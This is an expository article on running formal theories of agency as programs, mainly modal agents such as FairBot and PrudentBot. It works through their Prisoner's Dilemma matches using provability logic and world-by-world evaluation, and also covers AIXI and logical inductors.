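# Running formal theories of agency as programs: modal agents, AIXI approximations and logical inductors

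## What does it mean to run a theory of agency as a program?

A theory of rational agency is a mathematical account of how an agent should form beliefs and choose actions. Such theories usually describe idealised agents with unlimited time to think, and some describe agents that no computer could fully imitate. Researchers have still written programs for several of them, including modal agents, AIXI and logical inductors. Modal agents idealise how to deal with another agent, AIXI how to learn from experience, and logical inductors how to estimate mathematical facts before anyone has proved them.

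Modal agents play a game of cooperation in which each agent can read the other's source code before moving. A modal agent's move depends only on what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour. The simplest interesting example, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) developed the idea in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and proved that such agents can cooperate without being copies of each other and without being open to exploitation.

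The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It is an ideal reinforcement learner, an agent that receives observations and numerical rewards from its environment and chooses actions to maximize reward. Because AIXI doesn't know at the start which environment it is in, it considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. It updates the weights as evidence comes in and plans for the highest expected reward across all of them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats Universal AI, the theory to which AIXI belongs, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

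Logical inductors deal with uncertainty that standard probability theory leaves out. Someone may know how to compute the 87,653rd digit of π and still not know whether it is a 7, because the calculation takes time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that if the digit is a 7, the laws of probability require a perfect reasoner to be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. The paper instead treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical sentences, where a share pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The prices must not allow any efficiently computable trading strategy to make unlimited profit while risking only a bounded amount.

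### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

Modal agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the traditional payoffs, with the row player's payoff first. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the same payoffs.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
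| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting if the column player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the column player defects. Defecting is therefore better for the row player in either case, and the same is true for the column player. If both defect, they get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Any payoffs in the same order produce the same dilemma.

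In a program game, each of two players submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs its player's move. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by replacing only their own. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) traces such games back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. The term "program equilibrium" comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which starts from von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that it and other programs can read and compare.

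Tennenholtz's main example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and it yields the cooperation that the ordinary game rules out. Tennenholtz proved that the same method works in games generally, for any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on them.

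CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison, and this looks circular. A program cannot hold a complete quotation of itself, since the quotation would have to contain another quotation, and so on without end. Programmers avoid the regress with a quine, a program that reconstructs its own source. In the language Python, two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap in it. The second fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which is these same two lines. A CliqueBot rebuilds its own source in the same way from a longer template, but compares it with the opponent's source instead of printing it. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that any program that expects its own source as an extra input can be replaced by one that behaves identically and builds the source itself. A tournament organiser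 could also supply the source. In *Prisoner's Dilemma with visible source code*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant asked why the organiser should not hand each program its own code along with the opponent's.

CliqueBot recognises only exact copies of itself. If one of two CliqueBots has an added comment or is written in a different notation, they defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such agents to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". FairBot avoids this problem because it looks for a proof about what the opponent does, so the wording of the opponent's code does not matter.

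### Incomputable, computable and tractable

A problem is computable if some program halts with the right answer on every input, and incomputable if no such program exists, however fast the machine. A computable problem is tractable if some program can solve it with a practical amount of time and memory. Theorists usually take this to mean that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

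CliqueBot's decision is tractable because it takes only one pass through two files. A program can also decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *k* symbols, by listing every string up to that length and checking each one. But with an alphabet of 20 symbols and a limit of 100, the list has about 10<sup>130</sup> entries. Better search methods exist, but Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) still consider a complete search impractical in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They study agents that search for proofs up to a length limit, and they prove what those agents do without running them.

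AIXI is incomputable, and Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that, under its usual definition, it is not even limit computable. A problem is limit computable if it has an anytime algorithm, which is a program that can be stopped at any point for a provisional answer and whose answers eventually come close to the truth, though nobody can tell when. Whether a given program ever halts is incomputable but limit computable, because an algorithm can run the program, answer "no" for as long as it keeps going, and change to "yes" if it stops. One reason AIXI is not limit computable is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and no amount of approximation can establish an exact tie. The other is that the usual definition of long-run reward counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing observations.

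An agent avoids both difficulties, and is limit computable, if it accepts any action within a small margin of the best and uses a different definition of long-run reward. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal that isn't limit computable would be useless as a guide to practical research. But they also note that the original AIXI had already inspired "some impressive applications", which counts somewhat against such a strong requirement.

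### How a program can stand to a theory

For modal agents, a program can compute exactly what the ideal agents would do. Their rules can be written in provability logic, a formal system for reasoning about what can be proved, and a mechanical procedure settles every question in that system. A program that applies this procedure, called an evaluator, works out how two agents would act without being either of them. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* used an evaluator written by two of its authors to check its results.

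Barasz and colleagues introduce their agents as algorithms but then prove theorems about logical formulas, whose proofs may be of any length. They call this a "bait-and-switch" and justify it by noting that versions of the key theorems hold for agents with a sufficiently high limit on proof length. A correct evaluator therefore determines which ideal agents cooperate with each other, and it can be used to catch mistakes in matches worked out by hand. It doesn't show how long a real FairBot would need to find its proof.

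AIXI cannot be computed exactly, so programmers replace the parts that no machine can carry out. MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, replaces the set of all computable environments with a much smaller family of predictive models, and exhaustive planning with random sampling of possible futures. Running the program shows how well this approximation performs and how much computation it uses, but provides weaker evidence about AIXI. If the program plays badly, the cause may be AIXI itself, the smaller family of models, too little sampling, or an error in the code, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

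The logical induction algorithm is computable, so a programmer could in principle implement it exactly as Garrabrant and colleagues wrote it, without substituting approximations. They call it "ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect. A faithful run can mostly show how much computation the algorithm uses and how it behaves in its first few time steps, though the good properties proven for it may appear much later.

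Writing the program can also expose an assumption that the mathematics left unstated, sometimes before anything runs. The payoff table above has no entry for a program that never gives an answer, yet any real program game needs one. Tennenholtz used a language without loops, in which every program halts, and assigned a very low payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program. A participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed that a player whose program fails to halt should get the payoff for cooperating, while the opponent gets the payoff for facing a defector. Under that rule, failing to halt is always worse for a player than defecting. Each rule defines a slightly different game, and an analysis that never mentions halting implicitly assumes one of them.

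### What a finite run can and cannot test

Many of the theorems about these agents concern limits. A probability converges to 1 if, for every margin, however small, there is some day after which it stays within that margin of 1. A theorem can establish this without specifying the day, so a program whose probabilities are poor for its first thousand days may still converge. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a logical inductor's prices are changed in any way on any finite number of days, the result is still a logical inductor. No finite record of prices could therefore show that a process fails the definition.

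Theorems about agents with a limit on proof length often apply only when the limit is sufficiently large. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a length-limited relative of FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the agent that always cooperates, for every limit above some threshold. Their argument shows that the threshold exists but does not compute it. If an experimenter set the limit at 1,000 symbols and saw the agent defect against CooperateBot, the result would be consistent with the theorem and would show that the threshold is above 1,000.

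A finite run can test a finite claim, such as the result of a particular match or an error bound with all its constants filled in. It can also refute a universal conjecture by turning up a counterexample. But experiments can't establish some faults. Researchers once conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in any computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that the conjecture is false, because AIXI's initial weights can make the agent expect zero reward forever if it ever departs from some arbitrary policy. The agent then never tries anything else, so it never gets evidence that this expectation is wrong. An observer would see only that the agent had not explored yet, and it took a proof to show that it never would.

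Running a theory as a program can catch mistakes that people make in definitions and long derivations. Programs seem less necessary for finding theorems. The essay *Agent foundations* draws a comparison with computer science, where, once researchers had a good definition of computation, they could make progress on important questions without checking back with reality. This is a fair description of how the theorems about agency came about.

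When a run disagrees with a theorem, the most likely explanation is a bug. The easiest way to look for one is to test cases small enough to solve by hand. For example, FairBot must defect against DefectBot, which always defects, because a sound formal system cannot prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. If the evaluator reports any other result, it has a bug. A second implementation by a different team also helps, because two teams are unlikely to make the same coding mistake, though both may misread the paper in the same way.

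Machine-checked proof goes further. The proof assistant Lean turns every proof into an object that a small core program, the kernel, checks. *Introduction to Lean*, a set of lecture notes, explains that only the kernel has to be correct, because bugs in the tens of thousands of lines around it cannot make it accept a false proof. Duclaux and colleagues relied on this when they had AI models write most of their roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. The kernel does not check whether the definitions capture the intended theory, so people still have to read the ten definitions in this case.

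Their work also showed that a published example was wrong because of an error in its reasoning, which debugging could not have fixed. In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell described an agent, DIMCID, that defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They held that it would cooperate with CooperateBot, which never defects. In fact, for any sufficiently high limit on proof length, DIMCID defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot. An if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a short enough proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the if-then statement. DIMCID would find that proof and defect. The formal system can therefore show that if "DIMCID defects" has a short enough proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a sentence has a proof whenever the system can show that its provability would make it true, so the proof that DIMCID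 defects exists.

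## How does a program work out what two modal agents will do?

Löb's theorem, which the argument about DIMCID relied on, also implies that two FairBots cooperate. It is the main axiom of a logic that lets a program work out the result of their match without searching for proofs.

### Arithmetic, provability and the box

Modal agents choose their actions based on what can be proved in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, counting, addition, multiplication and induction. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, so a program can check it line by line.

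Every statement in PA is about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to code every formula and proof as a number. "Some number codes a proof of A" is then a statement about numbers too. Logicians write this as □A, where the box means "it is provable that". Programs also have code numbers, so PA can express both "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" and the statement that this is provable.

Everything that PA proves is true of the whole numbers, so whenever □A is true, A is true. But PA does not prove □A → A for every sentence A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences equivalent to their own provability, and that Martin Löb found the answer three years later. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

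If A is ⊥, a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □A → A becomes □⊥ → ⊥. This is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can therefore prove its own consistency only if it also proves a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Logicians can still add PA's consistency (¬□⊥) to PA as an axiom, which gives PA+1. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent (¬□□⊥), and so on.

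Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL, keeps only the part of this reasoning that uses "and", "or", "not", "if" and the box. Its axioms are the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic and two principles about provability:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B): if an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half.
- □(□A → A) → □A: this is Löb's theorem, stated inside the logic.

GL has two rules of inference. B follows from A and A → B, and □A follows from A if A is a theorem. Arbital's *Provability logic*, an entry on a site of mathematical explanations, gives Robert Solovay's result that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. GL has no quantifiers such as "for every number", and unlike arithmetic as a whole, it is decidable.

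### Agents as formulas

Write X(Y) for the statement "X cooperates with Y". With the box, FairBot's rule takes one line:

FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)

CooperateBot's formula is ⊤, which is always true, and DefectBot's is ⊥. PrudentBot is an agent that Barasz and colleagues designed to take advantage of CooperateBot, with which FairBot needlessly cooperates. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot:

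PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot))

The part ¬□⊥ → … represents proof in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that PA's consistency implies it. If both conditions used only PA, PrudentBot would not cooperate with itself.

A modal agent's formula can refer to the opponent's move against the agent itself and against a fixed, finite list of simpler modal agents. Every such reference must be inside a box, which logicians call being "fully modalized". An agent has rank 0 if its formula refers only to the opponent's move against the agent itself. It has rank 1 if the formula also refers to moves against agents of rank 0, and so on. FairBot has rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula refers to the opponent's move against DefectBot. The ranks ensure that every chain of references from one agent to another ends.

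An agent's rank depends on its references to third agents, not on the number of boxes in its formula. A comment on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates when it is provable that it is provable that the opponent cooperates. Its formula has one box inside another, but its rank is 0 because it refers to no third agent.

### Why a match has exactly one outcome

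FairBot's move against a second FairBot depends on the second one's move, which depends on the first one's. Circular rules don't always determine a single outcome. If two agents simply copied each other's moves, both cooperating and both defecting would fit their rules. If one copied and the other did the opposite, no pair of moves would fit. Barasz and colleagues mention that an earlier approach to program equilibrium, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, often had several solutions or none.

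Putting every mention of a move inside a box removes the difficulty. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed point theorem for GL in 1975. If p occurs only inside boxes in a formula A(p), then there is a formula B, without p, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). This B is unique up to provable equivalence in GL.

For example, Gödel built a sentence p that is equivalent to ¬□p, the statement that p is unprovable. The solution of p ↔ ¬□p is ¬□⊥, which does not contain p, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

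A match gives several such equations. *A primer on provability logic* explains that the theorem covers this case too, and that uniqueness extends to any arithmetical sentences that PA proves satisfy the equations, however they were found. The sentences describing the agents' actual moves meet this condition, so they must agree with the solution in GL, whatever language or style the agents were written in. CliqueBot defects against a reworded copy of itself that behaves identically, so it is not a modal agent.

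### Calculating the moves world by world

The fixed point theorem comes with procedures for constructing the solution as a formula, but a program can find a match's outcome without writing that formula down. Logicians also study GL through possible worlds, which are situations where each formula is either true or false. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum post about modal agents, compares this to using a truth table instead of a proof to settle a question in propositional logic.

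For a match it is enough to use a single row of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A boxed formula is true at a world if its content is true at every lower-numbered world. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Write an equation for each move that matters: each player's move against the other, and the moves in any matches with lower-rank agents to which their formulas refer.
2. At world 0, mark every boxed formula as true. There are no lower worlds where its content could fail.
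3. Use the equations to calculate every move at world 0.
4. Go up one world. Keep a boxed formula true if it was true at the previous world and its content was true there as well, and otherwise mark it false. Calculate the moves again.
5. Repeat step 4 until no boxed formula changes from one world to the next. The moves at that point are the outcome, with "true" meaning cooperation.

Each world's values depend only on lower worlds, so exactly one consistent assignment exists, which is a simple case of the fixed point theorem.

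The calculation must also stop. A boxed formula can change only once, from true to false, because a failure at one world makes it false at every higher world. The values of the boxed formulas at one world determine all the moves there, and hence the values of the boxed formulas at the next, so if none changes from one world to the next, none will ever change again. A match with 20 different boxed formulas therefore settles by world 20.

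A program that checked only the agents' moves could stop too early. Barasz and colleagues define a family of agents called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. Against CooperateBot, WaitFairBot with K = 100 has the value "false" at worlds 0 to 100 and "true" at every later world. Its move stays the same throughout worlds 0 to 100, but its boxed formulas keep changing.

The settled value is the right one because, as *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (2013) describes, every GL formula without letters is equivalent to some combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, using "and", "or" and "not". The formula with *n* boxes is true at worlds below *n* and false from world *n* upwards. In actual arithmetic all these formulas are false, since PA, PA+1 and the rest are consistent. Far enough up the row, therefore, each of these formulas in the solution has its actual truth value, and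 so does the solution.

In world 0, everything is provable, as if PA were inconsistent. Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom rules that world out. PA proves an agent's move if the move is the same in every world, and PA+*n* proves it if the move is the same from world *n* upwards.

### Four matches worked out

The table gives the value of "this agent cooperates" at each world.

| Match | Agent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above | Move |
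|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Either FairBot | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | FairBot | true | false | false | false | defects |
| | DefectBot | false | false | false | false | defects |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | PrudentBot | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
| | FairBot | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | PrudentBot | true | true | false | false | defects |
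| | CooperateBot | true | true | true | true | cooperates |

When FairBot meets itself, each copy's formula is a box around the other's cooperation. Both boxes are true at world 0, so both copies cooperate there. Both boxes are also true at world 1 because both copies cooperate at world 0, and the same happens at every later world.

Against DefectBot, FairBot's formula becomes □⊥. This is true at world 0, where every boxed formula is true, but false at world 1, because ⊥ is false at world 0.

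PrudentBot's match with FairBot uses the FairBot–DefectBot row, because PrudentBot cooperates only if the statement "if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot" is true at all lower worlds. The statement is true at world 0 because its if-clause, ¬□⊥, is false there, and it is true from world 1 on because FairBot defects against DefectBot at those worlds. PrudentBot's move therefore depends only on whether FairBot's cooperation is provable, and the match proceeds like one between two FairBots. PrudentBot cooperates with itself for the same reason, since its values against DefectBot are also "true" at world 0 and "false" afterwards.

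CooperateBot passes PrudentBot's first test because its cooperation is always provable. The second test requires a proof of "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". This statement is true at world 0, again only because ¬□⊥ is false there, and it is false at world 1. The box around it is therefore true at world 1 and becomes false at world 2, so PrudentBot defects and gets 5 to CooperateBot's 0.

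These rows agree with the hand proofs. Barasz and colleagues show that PA+1 proves FairBot defects against DefectBot, and that PA+2 proves PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. In the rows, FairBot's value settles at world 1 and PrudentBot's at world 2.

A fifth match shows how easy it is to make mistakes when working out a match by hand. Arbital's *Modal combat* pairs FairBot with a contrary agent, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates. The contrary agent's values are false, false, true, true and so on, and FairBot's are true, false, false, false and so on, so the contrary agent cooperates and FairBot defects. The Arbital page derives a correct formula for the contrary agent's move, equivalent to ¬□□⊥, but calls it arithmetically false. The formula is true, because it states that PA+1 is consistent. PA cannot prove it, so FairBot finds no proof that the contrary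 agent cooperates, and defects.

### The same result by Löb's theorem

Vladimir Slepnev first proved that FairBot cooperates with itself, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce the argument. It concerns two FairBots written by different people. A is the statement "the first cooperates with the second", and B is the statement "the second cooperates with the first".

1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
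2. PA therefore proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. If A ∧ B is provable, then A and B are each provable, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Combining these, PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, and both agents cooperate.

The proof is short, but someone had to think of applying Löb's theorem to A ∧ B. The world-by-world method takes the same steps for every match, so it needs no such idea. The two are closely related, because Löb's theorem is induction when applied to the row of worlds. If A is true at each world whenever it is true at all lower ones, then it is true at world 0, therefore at world 1, and so on.

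The row also shows why the FairBots don't both defect, which might seem just as consistent. At world 0 everything is provable, so an agent that cooperates when it finds a proof starts out cooperating. An agent could instead defect exactly when it can prove that its opponent defects. Against itself, that agent defects at world 0 and at every later world. Barasz and colleagues attribute the difference to the "positive criterion for action" in FairBot's definition.

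Checking worlds can also show whether two definitions describe the same agent. James Payor proposed a cooperation condition of the form □(□P → Q), where P is the agent's own cooperation and Q is its opponent's. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presents an agent with this rule as easier to reason about than the usual FairBot. It assumes that the agent defects and looks for a contradiction in lower worlds, which takes two worlds for Payor's rule and four for FairBot's.

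*Is there only one FairBot?* points out that the rules are equivalent. If P is true at some world, then □P → Q is true at every lower world, which makes P true at all of those worlds. □P is therefore true at each of them, and so is Q. This gives □Q, FairBot's own condition. Conversely, if Q is true at every lower world, then so is □P → Q. The two rules define the same agent, so the difference in difficulty came from how people wrote the proofs.

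### The programs that exist

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and wrote its evaluator. In a shorter version of the paper, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues describe the evaluator as a Haskell program that "efficiently calculates" the moves of two agents.

The program also helped in the search for new agents by making it easier to try out candidates. The group wanted an agent that nobody could exploit and that cooperated with itself and with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. An earlier candidate, Masquerade, met most of these conditions but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found PrudentBot only after they had the program, though the theorem about PrudentBot rests on its proof.

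In February 2015, researchers extended the Haskell code to single-agent decision problems. They added an agent based on a modal version of updateless decision theory (UDT). It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action that provably leads to each one, and takes the first such action it finds. If it finds none, it takes a default action.

The researchers tried the program on a form of Newcomb's problem. The agent can take one closed box, or that box and a second one with a small sum in it. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if and only if it can prove that the agent will take only that box. The program calculated that the agent takes its default action, whatever that is. The researchers thought they had already proved a different result on a whiteboard. They rechecked that proof, found a mistake, and then proved the program's result by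 hand.

This case is easy to get wrong because the agent's action changes between worlds before it settles. Suppose the agent uses PA and considers taking one box before taking both. It takes one box at world 0, both boxes at worlds 1 and 2, and one box again at world 3. It takes the default action only from world 4 on. At each earlier world, some statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, it gets this outcome" is true at all lower worlds, sometimes only because the agent doesn't take that action there.

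Here the program corrected the people, although they had written it quickly and asked others to check it.

Sevilla published another implementation, which came out of a summer school, in *Modal logic in the Wolfram Language* (2016). It can compute the results of these matches, known as modal combat, and includes some other tools for modal logic. Sevilla later called it hugely inefficient but possibly useful to someone who wants the results of a couple of matches.

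General programs for GL also exist, though they were not written for these agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 2007 automated theorem prover by Goré and Kelly, and the proof assistant HOL Light now includes a GL library with a decision procedure. Like Lean, HOL Light relies on a small trusted core, so it could check a match more reliably than a second program written from scratch.

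### What a match costs

GL's general decision problem is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the formula's length, but it is as hard as any problem that can be solved this way. Complexity theorists generally expect the hardest of these problems to need more than polynomial time. *A primer on provability logic* says this "sounds pretty bad" but suggests that the formulas of interest may be short enough for it not to matter.

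A better reason for the evaluator's speed is that the equations in a match fix every letter, so each world has only one possible set of values. The general problem is to decide whether a formula holds whatever its letters stand for, which may require checking many combinations. Arbital notes that GL formulas without letters can be decided in polynomial time. *Complexity of the variable-free fragments of non-normal modal logics (extended version)* (2025) gives the same result for a range of logics starting with GL. It contrasts them with another family, including the basic modal logic K, where deciding even formulas without letters is PSPACE-hard.

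If the equations of a match contain *b* different boxed formulas and *s* symbols in total, the program following the steps above visits at most *b* + 1 worlds and does roughly *s* operations at each. A match with 1,000 symbols and 200 boxed formulas would take around 200,000 operations, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The matches in the table need a few dozen operations each.

References to other agents add equations, but not very many if the program stores and reuses each result. If each player belongs to a group of five, made up of itself and all the agents it refers to directly or indirectly, there are at most 25 pairings and 50 moves to calculate. A program that recalculated a lower-rank match every time a formula mentioned it could take much longer.

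### What the evaluator needs to be given

None of these operations searches for a proof. LaVictoire and colleagues describe the agents as computationally intractable and let them consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement is provable. The evaluator uses theorems about GL instead of the oracle. It predicts that two ideal FairBots will cooperate, but it does not produce the proof that either of them would find.

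The evaluator takes a pair of modal formulas as input, not source code, so someone has to supply the formulas. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains that this is done by looking at what a program's source does and writing a formula that expresses it. PA must be able to prove that the formula matches the program's behaviour. If the translation is wrong, even an evaluator with no bugs will give the wrong answer about the program. An opponent like CliqueBot, which compares source texts, has no suitable formula.

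The method also depends on each agent referring to finitely many others. *Infinite modal combat some observations* examines what happens without this limit. The evaluator can still handle an infinite family whose members share the same formula and differ only in which other members they refer to, because they all behave like a single ordinary modal agent, which it can evaluate instead.

Other families can encode hard mathematics. The notes construct an agent, ProveCollatzBot, that cooperates with itself only if it can prove the Collatz conjecture. According to this conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. To work out the agent's match against itself, an evaluator would have to find out whether PA proves the conjecture.

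No rule can make an agent cooperate with exactly those opponents whose values eventually settle on cooperation, if the rule has to work for every opponent. With such a rule, someone could also build an agent that defects in exactly those cases. Against a copy of itself, that agent could settle on neither cooperation nor defection, because settling on either would make it do the other.

The notes also sketch an agent called EvenBot, which cooperates only if the first world where its opponent cooperates is even-numbered. No ordinary modal agent behaves this way, but a program could still calculate EvenBot's moves in polynomial time. The definition was unfinished, and the notes leave open whether some natural extension of modal agents would include EvenBot and exclude ProveCollatzBot.

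## How far does the cooperation of modal agents reach when matches are computed?

Barasz and colleagues call the cooperation of modal agents robust because it survives differences between the agents that would make two CliqueBots defect. Two FairBots cooperate even if they look for proofs in theories that contradict each other, such as PA+1 and PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. The world-by-world method makes it easy to vary the agents further and see where cooperation stops. The tables in this section come from applying that method by hand, and each takes a few minutes to check.

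### PrudentBot with only one proof system

PrudentBot uses PA for its first test and PA+1 for its test against DefectBot. A programmer might simplify it by using PA for both:

PA-only PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PA-only PrudentBot) ∧ □¬X(DefectBot)

| Match | Agent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-only PrudentBot against FairBot | PA-only PrudentBot | true | false | false | false | defects |
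| | FairBot | true | true | false | false | defects |
| PA-only PrudentBot against itself | Either copy | true | false | false | false | defects |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore false there, and the box around it is false from world 1 on. This makes the version of PrudentBot that uses only PA defect against FairBot, and FairBot defects in return one world later. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot because it cannot rule out that it proves the false statement "DefectBot cooperates", in which case FairBot would cooperate. PA+1 can rule this out.

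PA-only PrudentBot defects against every modal agent, not only in these two matches. It cooperates only with an opponent that, at every world, cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. No modal agent can do both at world 0, because all its boxed formulas are true there and so it makes the same move against every opponent.

Using a stronger system than PA+1 has the opposite effect. One example is the agent that cooperates when it is provable that its opponent provably cooperates. Against DefectBot its values are true, true, then false from there on, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against it, as a comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* points out. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for its DefectBot test would cooperate. The comment, whose writer worked on the problem with the AI model Claude, also uses this agent to answer the question in the post's title,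 since it has rank 0, cooperates with itself and is unexploitable, but isn't FairBot. The argument is a proof and didn't need an evaluator.

### Waiting too long for FairBot

WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+*K* is consistent and PA+*K* proves that its opponent cooperates. For *K* = 1 the formula is:

WaitFairBot(X) ↔ ¬□□⊥ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → X(WaitFairBot))

PA+1 is consistent, so the first half of the formula never stops the agent from cooperating. But PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, which makes WaitFairBot's cooperation harder to prove.

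| Match | Agent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaitFairBot against FairBot | WaitFairBot | false | false | false | false | defects |
| | FairBot | true | false | false | false | defects |
| WaitFairBot against a FairBot that uses PA+2 | WaitFairBot | false | false | true | true | cooperates |
| | FairBot using PA+2 | true | true | true | true | cooperates |

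The ordinary FairBot stops cooperating at world 1 because WaitFairBot defected at world 0. WaitFairBot needs FairBot to cooperate at world 1, so neither agent cooperates at any later world. A FairBot that uses PA+2, but not one that uses PA+1, ignores both worlds 0 and 1, so it is still cooperating when WaitFairBot starts cooperating.

A stronger system only postpones the problem. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot cannot achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once *K* is large enough. An evaluator can confirm this for only one agent and one *K* at a time. The general claim needs a proof, which the paper only sketches in a footnote because the full version made the section too long.

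The rows suggest a short argument. WaitFairBot defects against everyone at worlds 0 to *K*, as DefectBot does. An opponent's move at world *K* depends only on lower worlds, so it is the same as against DefectBot. If *K* is large enough, that move is defection. WaitFairBot needs its opponent to cooperate at world *K* and every later world, so it defects forever.

The stronger claim proposed in the footnote, that the other agent also defects, isn't always true. One counterexample is an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. This agent defects against DefectBot but cooperates with WaitFairBot for every *K*, because WaitFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. WaitFairBot exploits it by defecting, but the theorem still holds because there is no mutual cooperation.

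### Why no modal agent is best

An optimal agent would do at least as well against every opponent as any other agent could. No program is optimal among programs in general, because for any program someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Modal agents cannot single out a program by its text, so optimality might seem more achievable among them.

TrollBot rules it out. It cooperates with an agent exactly when PA proves that the agent cooperates with DefectBot:

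TrollBot(X) ↔ □X(DefectBot)

TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but no agent can get TrollBot's cooperation while defecting against DefectBot, because PA proves nothing false. An agent therefore has to accept 0 points against DefectBot to have a chance of 3 or 5 against TrollBot. Arbital leaves it as an exercise whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. TrollBot defects against itself because its formula becomes □□⊥, which is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false afterwards.

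If two modal agents act differently against some third modal agent, the same trick can be used to build an opponent that tests for that difference, then rewards one agent and punishes the other. Barasz and colleagues conclude that a useful definition of optimality must allow for agents that are punished for succeeding elsewhere.

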